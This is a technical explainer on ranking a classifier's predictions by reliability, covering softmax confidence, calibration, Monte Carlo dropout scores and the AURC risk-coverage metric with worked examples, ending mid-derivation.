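# Ranking a classifier's predictions by reliability: Monte Carlo dropout, AURC, AUSE and corrections for noisy weights

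## Ranking a classifier's predictions by reliability

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as labeling a scan "benign" or "malignant". Some of its predictions are wrong, and usually nobody has time to check them all. Ranking predictions by reliability means giving each one a score and sorting them from most to least trusted. The least trusted predictions can then be sent to a person or withheld. Researchers have proposed many such scores. One of the best known comes from Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a neural network several times with random units switched off and estimates uncertainty from the outputs. AURC and AUSE measure the quality of a ranking by how much error remains as the least trusted predictions are removed.

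In the Dutch breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a test of an alternative by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 past exams. They let an AI system decide alone when its uncertainty was low and sent every other exam to the two radiologists. They set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The system handled 38% of the exams alone, and the cancer detection rate was nearly unchanged, at 6.6 per thousand compared with 6.7 under the normal procedure.

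For this arrangement to work, the uncertainty measure has to rank wrong predictions as the least reliable, so that radiologists review them. The AI system working alone would have missed two of the cancers that RSNA illustrates, but their uncertainty values were high (0.86 and 0.98), so radiologists would have seen them. A third cancer, in a 52-year-old woman, got a low malignancy score and an uncertainty of only 0.57, which counted as certain. Only this third error was dangerous, because nobody would have looked at her images under the hybrid scheme.

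Ranking predictions by confidence rarely separates the correct ones from the errors completely. *MedJev* (2026) presents a medical image model that is right on 62.33% of all test cases and on 92.67% of the 14.4% it is most confident about. That ranking is useful, but about one in fourteen of the most trusted cases is still wrong, and clinicians still have to review the other cases, which make up more than 85% of the total.

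### From logits to a confidence score

A neural classifier with $K$ classes ends by computing $K$ real numbers, one per class, called logits. In the usual design the last layer takes a vector of features $\phi(x)$, which the earlier layers have computed from the input $x$, and forms weighted sums of them: $z(x) = W\phi(x) + b$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

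$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ is the one with the largest probability. The 0/1 error is 1 if $\hat{y}(x)$ differs from the true label $y$ and 0 if they agree, so every mistake counts equally.

A confidence score is any function $\kappa(x)$ that assigns a number to the prediction for $x$, with higher values for predictions that deserve more trust. An uncertainty score reverses this order. Given a chosen threshold $\tau$, the system returns its prediction when $\kappa(x) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. With a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer predictions and, if the score ranks predictions well, a smaller share of the accepted ones are wrong.

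This option to abstain, called the reject option, is much older than deep learning. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) credit it to C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition and to later work that formalised it.

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network gives to its predicted class (0.84 in the example above). Some papers call it softmax response. It requires no extra computation, because the network already produces it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, established it as the baseline for comparing other scores. They measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher maximum softmax probability than a randomly chosen error. This happened 97% of the time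 for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 93% for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 87% for similar photographs in a hundred classes (CIFAR-100). A random score would give 50%.

The same experiments showed that the maximum softmax probability is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is correct. On MNIST, it averaged 86% for wrong predictions and 91% for random noise. It was still useful for ranking predictions, because correct ones tended to score higher than wrong ones.

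Ten years later, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat the baseline as the standard for predicting an image classifier's failures. They cite large evaluations in which no other score computed from the logits alone consistently beat it. A method that needs twenty passes through the network, or five separately trained networks, has to do better than this baseline, which needs only one pass, to justify the extra computation.

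A classifier's own confidence can be a weak guide to which of its predictions are correct. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) studies dermatology photographs in cases where a patient's file holds several pictures and the classifier is right on some and wrong on others. It tests how well scores that need no training data can tell those pictures apart. Only the classifier's confidence did clearly better than chance, and it ranked the correctly classified picture above the misclassified one just 58 to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset.

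Shin and Kim give one reason why errors can receive high confidence. In one of the networks they study, the last layer receives 768 features per image, and the maximum softmax probability compresses them into one number. When an image's features change slightly, that number depends, to a first approximation, on movement in a single direction and not on movement in the other 767. So an image can look quite unlike the correctly classified members of its predicted class and still get the same score as a typical one. Shin and Kim note that the ignored directions could hold useful information, but the geometry alone does not show that they do.

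### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score can be wrong in two ways that people often confuse. It can rank predictions in the wrong order, or it can be miscalibrated, meaning that its values don't match the observed frequencies. Among all predictions with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated classifier gets 80% right.

If three predictions have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, squaring them gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.36. If the original confidences were calibrated, the squared ones are far too low, but the predictions are still in the same order. Any threshold on the original scale therefore has an equivalent on the squared scale that accepts the same predictions. A hospital that refers the least trusted 30% of its scans would refer the same scans with either set of confidences.

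Conversely, a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and useless, as Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 for every prediction, its calibration error is zero, but nobody can tell from the score which 10% of the predictions are wrong.

Overconfidence, a common explanation for bad confidence scores, is a calibration problem and need not hurt the ranking. Verboom, in the mammography release, says the predicted probability of malignancy is a poor guide to certainty because deep networks are overconfident. If the same increasing function inflates every score, the order stays the same. The ranking suffers only when some errors are inflated more than the correct predictions around them.

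Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, split uncertainty estimation into ranking and calibration. They focus on ranking because calibration already had many effective solutions. Rabanser and Papernot point out that a calibration step applying an increasing function to the scores cannot move an error lower in the ranking.

Temperature scaling, the most widely used calibration method, is a partial exception. It divides all the logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. This preserves the order of the classes within each image, and so the predicted class, but it can change how images rank against each other. Suppose image A has one serious rival class, whose logit is 1 below the top, and image B has ten rivals, each 4 below the top. At $T = 1$ their maximum softmax probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.85, so B ranks higher.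 At $T = 2$ they are about 0.62 and 0.42, so A ranks higher. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution, which adds more probability to B's ten weak rivals combined than to A's single strong one.

In practice, calibration seems to have little effect on the ranking. When Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three networks trained on CIFAR-100, calibration improved on all three but the quality of the ranking hardly changed. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) report a similar result with a more flexible calibration method in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*. They trained groups of five networks to classify thyroid nodules on 5,000 ultrasound images and to pass doubtful ones to a radiologist. Calibrating the networks cut the calibration error by about half, from 0.029 to 0.014, but gave no detectable improvement in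 the ranking based on the study's main uncertainty score.

### The ideal order and the hindsight oracle

What would a perfect ranking look like? Write $e(x)$ for the probability that the classifier's prediction on input $x$ is wrong:

$$e(x) = \Pr\big(Y \neq \hat{y}(x) \mid X = x\big)$$

The ideal order sorts inputs by this quantity. In the condition that Geifman and colleagues set for an optimal score, written in this notation, any two inputs must satisfy

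$$\kappa(x_1) \leq \kappa(x_2) \iff e(x_1) \geq e(x_2)$$

No score that depends only on the input can rank predictions better than the error probability $e(x)$. Suppose the system accepts a case with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping them lowers the expected number of errors among accepted cases by 0.2 without changing how many cases are accepted. Such a swap is always possible unless the accepted cases are those with the smallest $e(x)$.

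If the softmax probabilities were the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability would equal $1 - e(x)$ and would produce the ideal order. Other scores can improve on it only because trained networks' softmax probabilities differ from the true ones. The ideal order also depends on the classifier. A second network that makes mistakes on different inputs has a different $e(x)$, so a score that is ideal for the first network may rank the second one's predictions badly.

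The ideal order differs from the hindsight oracle, a more demanding benchmark that uses the true labels to rank every correct prediction ahead of every error. Geifman and colleagues plot the oracle's ranking alongside a ranking by maximum softmax probability for a CIFAR-100 network with an error rate of about 29%. About 6% of the predictions in the more trusted half of the softmax ranking were wrong, while the oracle's ranking had no errors in the first 71% of images.

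We can't tell from the two curves alone how much of that difference a better score could remove. Suppose a hundred scans look equally ambiguous, and each has a 10% chance that the predicted class is wrong. About ten of the predictions will be wrong. Every order of these scans is ideal because $e(x)$ is the same for all of them, and the system should expect 10% errors whatever share it accepts. The hindsight oracle accepts about ninety of the scans with no errors. No function of the image can match that, because nothing in the images distinguishes the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

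Rabanser and Papernot list label noise as a source of the shortfall from the oracle, separate from ranking error. They tested this on versions of the CIFAR datasets that human annotators had relabelled. On the images where annotators disagreed most, accuracy among the accepted predictions fell further below the oracle's curve. Part of a classifier's distance from the oracle therefore comes from noise in the labels and should not be attributed to the score.

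The ideal order is also impractical because nobody can observe $e(x)$. Each test image has one recorded label, which the prediction either matches or does not. Researchers can only sort many predictions and count the errors in each part of the ranking.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A prediction can be unreliable because the image is ambiguous, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. For example, two nodules can look identical on ultrasound but have different biopsy results, and more training images would not change that. A prediction can also be unreliable because the network has not learned enough about that kind of image, such as a rare type of tumour that hardly appears in the training set. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Eusebi and colleagues attribute it to limited data or a badly specified model, so better data or a better model could in principle reduce it.

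Both raise the probability of error, and the ideal order depends on the total. A score that captures only one of them can sort cases wrongly. For example, suppose ten networks fit the training data equally well and their average probability is the true one.

| Image | What the ten networks give | Average for the predicted class | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all ten: benign 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
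| B | five: benign 0.80; five: benign 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| C | five: benign 0.99; five: malignant 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

From most to least trusted, the ideal order is B, A, C. A score that measures only how much the networks disagree gives A, B, C. It puts A first because the networks agree perfectly about A, even though they all give it nearly even odds. A score that measures only the average doubt within each network gives C, B, A. It puts C first because each network is nearly certain about C, even though half of them are wrong. The maximum of the averaged probabilities gives the ideal order, because both disagreement between networks and doubt within each network lower it.

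The first of these failures occurred with real images in the thyroid study. Sadib and colleagues used mutual information as their main score, which measures how far the five networks disagree about an image. They compared it with the maximum softmax probability of the averaged output, using AURC, on which lower is better. Mutual information scored 0.045 and maximum probability 0.031, a difference well outside the statistical noise. When they built the full referral rule on each score, 0.39% of malignant nodules received a suggestion against biopsy with mutual information and 0.14% with maximum probability, at similar workloads for the radiologists. These percentages rest on a handful of patients' images and their error ranges overlap, so the evidence about the ranking is much firmer than the evidence about missed cancers. Sadib and colleagues said they kept mutual information as their main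 score because they had set out to study disagreement between networks, and it was the score that measured it.

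## How Monte Carlo dropout produces an uncertainty score

The thyroid study needed five separately trained networks to measure disagreement about an image. Monte Carlo dropout gets different outputs from a single network by randomly disabling parts of it.

Dropout began as a training technique. Each time the network processes a training image, dropout sets each unit in certain layers to zero with probability $r$, the dropout rate. The pattern of zeros is called a mask, and each pass uses a new random mask. The network therefore can't depend on any single unit, which reduces overfitting. At test time, dropout is normally turned off. All units are active, the weights are scaled down to compensate, and the same image always gives the same output.

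Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving the masks on at test time. The same image goes through the network $T$ times with a fresh mask on each pass. If $p_k^{(t)}(x)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ on pass $t$, the averaged probability is

$$\bar{p}_k(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_k^{(t)}(x)$$

The predicted class $\hat{y}(x)$ is the one with the largest average. It can differ from the class the network predicts with dropout turned off, so Monte Carlo dropout can change the accuracy as well as the ranking.

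Gal and Ghahramani illustrated the idea with twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last. They ran 100 passes per image through a network with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. Around the middle of the rotation, the probability of the predicted class varied widely between passes. They suggested that a system should ask a human to label such an image.

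### Several scores from the same passes

The passes give a table of $T \times K$ probabilities, and a ranking needs one number per image. The simplest choice is the maximum mean probability, $\max_k \bar{p}_k(x)$, which is a confidence score. Predictive entropy is an uncertainty score that uses the whole averaged distribution:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{p}_k(x)\ln \bar{p}_k(x)$$

It is zero when the average puts all its probability on one class and largest when every class is equally likely. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the single passes, which leaves only the part that comes from disagreement between them:

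$$I(x) = H(x) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{(t)}(x)\ln p_k^{(t)}(x)\right)$$

The variance of the predicted class's probability also measures disagreement:

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(p_{\hat{y}}^{(t)}(x) - \bar{p}_{\hat{y}}(x)\right)^2$$

These scores can rank the same images differently. The table lists the probability of the predicted class on each of three passes for three inputs to a two-class network. Entropies are calculated with the natural logarithm, so they are in nats.

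| Input | Three passes | Maximum mean probability | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.99, 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

For B, the individual passes have entropies of about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.68, which average 0.26. Subtracting this average from the predictive entropy of 0.50 gives a mutual information of 0.24. A has the same predictive entropy, but each of its passes also has an entropy of 0.50, so its mutual information is 0.

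Maximum mean probability and predictive entropy rank A and B as equally reliable and C as least reliable. Mutual information and variance rank A and C as equally reliable and B as least reliable. A clinic that can review only one of the three cases would therefore review C under the first two scores and B under the other two. The term "dropout uncertainty" is ambiguous unless the score is named.

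With two classes, predictive entropy and maximum mean probability rank predictions in the same order. With three or more, they can disagree. Mean probabilities of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 have a higher maximum than 0.60, 0.40 and 0, but also a higher entropy (0.89 against 0.67). Variance and mutual information, which measure disagreement between passes, can also conflict. With two classes, two passes that give one class probabilities of 0.89 and 0.99 have the same variance as two that give it 0.50 and 0.60, but about five times the mutual information.

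The averaging step also varies between papers. *Toward Robust Image Classification* (2019) averages the logits, picks the class with the highest mean, and uses the standard deviation over the passes as its uncertainty score. Averaging B's logits and then applying the softmax would give about 0.95 instead of 0.80, because the two very confident passes have extreme logits. Ranking by that number would place B well ahead of A.

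### The Bayesian argument

Gal and Ghahramani use Bayesian statistics to explain why random masks reveal uncertainty. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's possible weights before seeing any data. The training data turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the labels well. To classify a new image, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. If plausible weights give different predictions for the image, the training data leave its class uncertain.

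Computing this posterior is infeasible for a large network, so variational inference replaces it with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, $q(\omega)$, where $\omega$ denotes all the weights. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

Dropout implies a particular family. For each layer $i$, training learns a matrix $M_i$, and the mask sets random columns of it to zero:

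$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } r\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-r\end{cases}$$

Column $j$ of the weight matrix multiplies the output of unit $j$ in the previous layer, so zeroing the column has the same effect as dropping the unit. Every pass with the masks on uses weights sampled from $q$, so no separate sampling step is needed.

To bring $q$ close to the posterior, variational inference minimises

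$$-\sum_{n}\int q(\omega)\,\log p(y_n \mid x_n, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The sum runs over the training examples and is small when weights drawn from $q$ predict the labels well. The KL term keeps $q$ near the prior $p(\omega)$. Gal and Ghahramani estimate each integral with a single random mask, which turns the sum into the ordinary dropout training loss. They approximate the KL term by a penalty on the squared size of the weights, known as weight decay, which most practitioners already use. On this argument, anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already doing approximate variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly on functions. The average over $T$ passes then estimates the prediction of $q$, with no change to the training.

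This derivation doesn't imply that errors will end up at the bottom of the ranking. The objective contains no term that compares the scores of correct and wrong predictions. Optimizing it also finds only the best distribution within the dropout family, which may match the posterior poorly. Gal warns in the *Uncertainty Quality* chapter of his doctoral thesis that variational methods underestimate uncertainty unless the true posterior belongs to the chosen family. Even an exact posterior would give the ideal order only if the model and prior were right and the score ranked predictions by their total chance of error, which mutual information does not do.

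Gal and Ghahramani's own measurements don't settle whether the score ranks predictions by reliability. On ten regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, dropout achieved a better predictive log-likelihood than two specialised Bayesian methods. That measure rewards accurate predictions with a suitable spread, and it can improve without changing which cases look most doubtful. For classification, they demonstrated the method with the rotated digit.

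### Is it really Bayesian?

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis et al., 2021) argues that MC dropout is essentially not Bayesian. The paper describes dropout as a switch on every weight, which sets the weight to either its learned value or zero. With $P$ weights there are $2^P$ combinations, and $q$ puts all its probability on these finitely many points, whereas a posterior over continuous weights normally spreads its probability over a region.

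They tested this on a small regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout gave 1,024 possible models, none of which had generated the data, so the true model had probability zero. Dropout's KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. For the Gaussian approximations they tried, it was between about 0.8 and 4.2.

Le Folgoc and colleagues also object to the shape of $q$. Its many separate peaks all come from one learned set of weights with different entries set to zero. They would be there even if the true posterior had only one peak, so they are not evidence of competing explanations. Another objection is that the user sets the dropout rate by hand, often to maximise accuracy. In their reading, dropout changes the Bayesian model by adding a prior that favours zeros, then draws the masks from this prior without fitting them to the data.

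Gal's thesis partly resolves the infinite divergence by approximating dropout's distribution with a mixture of Gaussians whose standard deviations are fixed at small values. The divergence is then finite, though nearly all the probability remains close to the same points. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) run into the same difficulty with a relative of dropout in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. They concede that the KL divergence between a discrete distribution and a continuous prior is ill-posed, and they call standard training a practical proxy for the variational objective. They keep the Bayesian interpretation as a motivation but do not claim strict equivalence.

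For ranking, the hand-set dropout rate is a more serious problem than the zero-probability result, because it directly controls how much the passes disagree. A distribution can miss the exact true weights and still include networks that make similar predictions. Five separately trained networks also amount to five points in weight space, yet Müller and colleagues describe such ensembles as an empirically powerful way to measure uncertainty.

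### Choosing the rate, the layers and the number of passes

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the effect of the rate for a very simple network. Its output is the sum of $N$ weights, each of which dropout may remove. After training to predict a quantity with average $\bar{y}$, the variance of the output over passes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \frac{N r(1-r)\,\bar{y}^2}{\big(N(1-r)+r\big)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\bar{y}^2}{N}$$

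where the approximation holds for large $N$. The variance grows with the rate and with the size of the output, and shrinks as the network gets wider. Neither the number of training examples nor their noise appears in the formula. With 500 weights and an average of 10, it predicts a variance of 0.05 at a rate of 0.2 and 0.20 at a rate of 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki measured 0.058 and 0.214. When they made the training data ten times as noisy, the figures rose only to 0.076 and 0.249.

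A similar calculation works for a classifier with dropout only before its last layer. In the usual implementation, the surviving features are divided by $1-r$ to keep their average size. The variance of the logit for class $k$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(z_k(x)\big) = \frac{r}{1-r}\sum_j W_{kj}^2\,\phi_j(x)^2$$

If the trained weights stay fixed, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies this variance by nine for every image, so ranking images by the variance of a given logit gives the same order at both rates. Rankings based on scores computed from the probabilities can change, because the softmax responds differently to large and small logits. In practice, people who change the rate usually change it for training too, which alters the weights and features.

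Users often choose the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search in which accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%, and the final classifier used 12.5%. This is a sensible way to choose a classifier, but the rate with the best accuracy doesn't necessarily give the best ranking. The best rate also depends on the size of the network. According to *Deep Insights*, another chapter of Gal's thesis, tuning moves the rate towards 50% in large models, while lowering the rate without changing the model's size reduces predictive uncertainty.

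The second choice is where to put the masks. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes dropout before every weight layer, but in their digit network they placed it only before the last layer. The astronomical classifier applies dropout after every batch normalisation step, which rescales the signals inside the network. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest keeping dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, because the dependence on output size is strongest when the masks sit just before the last layer. They tested only regression, so the advice may not apply to classifiers.

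Müller and colleagues tested dropout at different positions in object detectors, which locate and label things in photographs, and found that no single position was best for every network. They scored the rankings by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, where higher is better. Moving ordinary dropout in a single layer from the first of the adapted layers to the last raised the average score from 0.725 to 0.824 in one detector and from 0.822 to 0.894 in another. In a third, the score fell slightly, from 0.680 to 0.672.

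More passes leave less random error in the score. If the outputs for an input vary as much as B's, with a standard deviation of 0.27, the standard error of the averaged probability is about 0.085 with 10 passes and 0.027 with 100. Variances are harder to estimate. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a variance from 20 passes has a standard error of about a third of its true value, so images with similar variances may be ranked in a different order on the next run. Estimates of mutual information are also too low on average when there are few passes, and with one pass they are zero for every image.

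Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their regression curves but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. In Müller and colleagues' detectors, going from 5 to 20 passes made little difference. Twenty passes still take twenty times the computation of one. Gal and Ghahramani point out that running the passes in parallel would leave the waiting time unchanged, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that this isn't always possible on limited hardware. Dropout adds little computation when it comes only before the last layer, because the earlier layers give identical features on every pass and need to run only once.

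### Switching dropout on after training

Many existing networks were trained without dropout. Dropout injection adds dropout masks to a trained network only at test time, so it needs no retraining. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Fumera and Roli, 2023) compared it with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout on regression tasks.

A network trained without dropout has not learned to predict with units missing. Ledda and colleagues argue that its predictions should therefore deteriorate quickly as the dropout rate rises, while at very low rates the passes barely differ and the variance is far too small. On eight small tabular datasets, injecting dropout after training was on average more accurate than training with it, because dropping units during training made networks with only 50 or 100 hidden units less accurate. In a larger network that counts people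 in crowds, the error grew exponentially over the range of rates that had worked for the small networks, so the rate had to stay between 0.001 and 0.01.

To correct the tiny variances, they multiply all of them by one constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on a validation set. This greatly improved the likelihood. Because the rescaling preserves the order of the variances, it can improve the ranking only indirectly, by changing which dropout rate looks best.

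Ledda and colleagues left classification to future work. With a very low dropout rate, a classifier's averaged probabilities are almost identical to its ordinary softmax output, so the maximum mean probability gives nearly the same ranking as the one-pass baseline. Any substantially new ranking would have to come from the small differences between passes, measured by mutual information or variance.

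A short period of further training with the dropout masks on is a compromise. Müller and colleagues found that, with minimal fine-tuning, two of their trained detectors tolerated dropout rates of only about 0.01. After 20 passes through the training data, in which only the modified layers changed, they could use rates of up to 0.2.

### Tuning or replacing the masks

Because the dropout rate matters so much, several groups have tried to set it automatically. Concrete dropout learns it by gradient descent along with the weights. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues search for the rate and other settings with three general-purpose optimisers and add predictive entropy to the training loss. They report average gains of 2 to 3% in accuracy and in "uncertainty accuracy", the share of predictions that are either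 correct and certain or wrong and uncertain.

On one version of a synthetic two-class dataset, Asgharnezhad and colleagues' best optimiser raised uncertainty accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5%, while another reached only 76.5%. Uncertainty accuracy depends on a threshold between certain and uncertain predictions, so it can rise without any improvement in how the predictions are ranked. The entropy penalty is meant to produce high entropy for errors and low entropy for correct predictions, but the formula penalises entropy on every example, including the errors.

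*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the dropout rate separately for each layer and input at test time, without using labels. It bases each adjustment on how much information the masks destroy in the layer's output. In tests on synthetic data and medical images, it gave better calibration than fixed rates. Unlike Ledda and colleagues' common factor, a rate that varies by input can reorder the images, which may improve or worsen the ranking.

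Other methods change what the masks remove. In an image network, neighbouring positions in a layer carry similar information, so dropping isolated units has little effect. DropBlock removes whole patches instead. Stochastic depth removes entire blocks of layers, which is possible in networks with skip connections, where each block adds a correction to its input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \frac{b_l}{s_l}\,F_l(x_l)$$

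Here $F_l$ is the block's computation and $b_l$ is 1 with probability $s_l$ and 0 otherwise. When $b_l$ is 0, the input passes through unchanged. Dividing by $s_l$ keeps the block's average output the same. Many modern networks already use stochastic depth in training. Monte Carlo stochastic depth keeps it on at test time and averages $T$ passes as before.

Müller and colleagues compared the three kinds of mask in three object detectors, using the settings that best balanced accuracy and ranking for each combination. Stochastic depth ranked detections better than ordinary dropout in all three detectors, scoring 0.741 against 0.680, 0.778 against 0.668 and 0.784 against 0.726, but its detection accuracy was slightly lower each time. DropBlock had the best ranking in the third detector, at 0.813.

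The advantage of stochastic depth is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. In the first two detectors, it used a higher confidence threshold for keeping detections than dropout did, and Müller and colleagues found that higher thresholds generally improve the ranking score. When they averaged over all workable settings with masks in only the last adapted layer, stochastic depth scored 0.826 against 0.824 for dropout in the second detector, 0.908 against 0.894 in the third, and slightly lower than dropout in the first. Moving the masks to a different layer often changed the score more than replacing dropout with stochastic depth did.

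## How AURC and AUSE score a ranking

AURC and AUSE each measure the quality of a ranking with a single number, so researchers can compare dropout scores with each other and with the one-pass baseline. AURC comes from research on classifiers that can abstain, and AUSE comes from computer vision, where researchers first used it for estimates of motion in video. When every prediction counts as either right or wrong, a simple formula converts one measure into the other.

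### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions and two of them are wrong. A confidence score sorts the predictions from position 1, the most trusted, to position 10, the least trusted. One score produces ranking A, with the errors at positions 4 and 10. Another produces ranking D, with the errors at positions 6 and 7. The hindsight oracle puts the errors at positions 9 and 10.

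If the system accepts only the $k$ most trusted of $N$ predictions, its coverage is $k/N$. Its selective risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the 0/1 error of the prediction at position $j$. In ranking A, the first three predictions are right, so the selective risk starts at zero. The fourth is wrong, which raises the risk to one in four, or 0.25. The next five are right and lower it to one in nine. The last is wrong, so the risk ends at two in ten.

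| Accepted ($k$) | Ranking A | Ranking D | Oracle | Cost of an error at position $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.065 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 9 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
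| Mean | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.031 | 0.100 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. All three curves end at 0.2, the classifier's error rate, because the order makes no difference once the system accepts everything. AURC, the area under the curve, is the mean selective risk over all values of $k$:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Lower is better, so D scores slightly better than A on AURC. A particular user might still prefer A. At 50% coverage, A has one error among its five retained predictions and D has none. At 90% coverage, A has one error among nine and D has two. AURC gives every coverage the same weight, including very low ones that a hospital would probably never choose.

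### What each error costs

The last column of the table shows how much each error adds to AURC. An error at position $j$ is among the accepted predictions whenever $k$ is at least $j$, and each time it adds $1/k$ to the selective risk. Its total contribution is therefore

$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

and AURC is the sum of $w_j$ over the errors. *UtilityBench* (2026), which concerns language models whose errors differ in cost, includes this formula as a lemma. Ranking A scores 0.110 + 0.010 and ranking D scores 0.065 + 0.048. The error at position 4 costs A almost as much as both errors together cost D.

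Moving an error down one place, from $j$ to $j+1$, lowers AURC by $1/(jN)$. With ten predictions, that is 0.1 for a move from first to second place and 0.011 for a move from ninth to tenth. Moving an error down from near the top can therefore improve AURC much more than reordering the doubtful cases near the bottom.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what happens to these weights in a large dataset. Let $c$ be the share of predictions that rank at least as high as the error. Relative to an average position, the error then costs

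$$N w_j \approx -\ln c$$

In AURC, an error at the edge of the top 1% of the ranking gets 4.6 times the average weight, one in the middle gets 0.69 times, and one with 90% of predictions above it gets about a tenth. The weight is above average only in the top 37% of the ranking. Because the relative weights average exactly 1, Zhou and colleagues describe AURC as a redistribution of the classifier's ordinary error.

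Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the same weights to train language models to rank their own answers. They think it makes sense to emphasize confident errors, because these stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises, while low-confidence errors drop out early.

The weights depend only on position. If a missed tumour and a false alarm are the two errors in ranking A, AURC is 0.120 whichever of them is at position 4. *UtilityBench* proves in general that swapping a serious error with a minor one leaves AURC unchanged.

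Published AURC values can also differ slightly because papers use different formulas. Zhou and colleagues analyse a second estimator, which replaces $Nw_j$ with $\ln\frac{N+1}{j}$. It gives 0.111 for A and 0.106 for D, compared with 0.120 and 0.112 above. The two estimators converge as the test set grows, so the choice matters mainly for small test sets.

### Random order and the oracle

If the predictions are ranked in random order, each error is equally likely to land in any position, so it adds $1/N$ to the AURC on average, the mean of the last column. With $m$ errors, the expected AURC is therefore $m/N$, the classifier's error rate, which is 0.2 in the example. A score with an AURC near the error rate ranks the predictions no better than chance.

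This holds only on average. With ten predictions and two errors, a single random order can score anywhere from 0.031 to 0.486. With 10,000 predictions and an error rate of 0.29, nearly all random orders would score within about 0.01 of 0.29.

At the other extreme, even the oracle has an AURC above zero, because the system has to accept the errors eventually. Let $r$ now stand for the error rate instead of the dropout rate. The oracle makes no errors up to a coverage of $1-r$. At a higher coverage $c$, the accepted predictions include all the correct ones, which make up a share $1-r$ of the test set. The remaining $c-(1-r)$ are errors. The selective risk is therefore $1-(1-r)/c$, and its area for a large test set is

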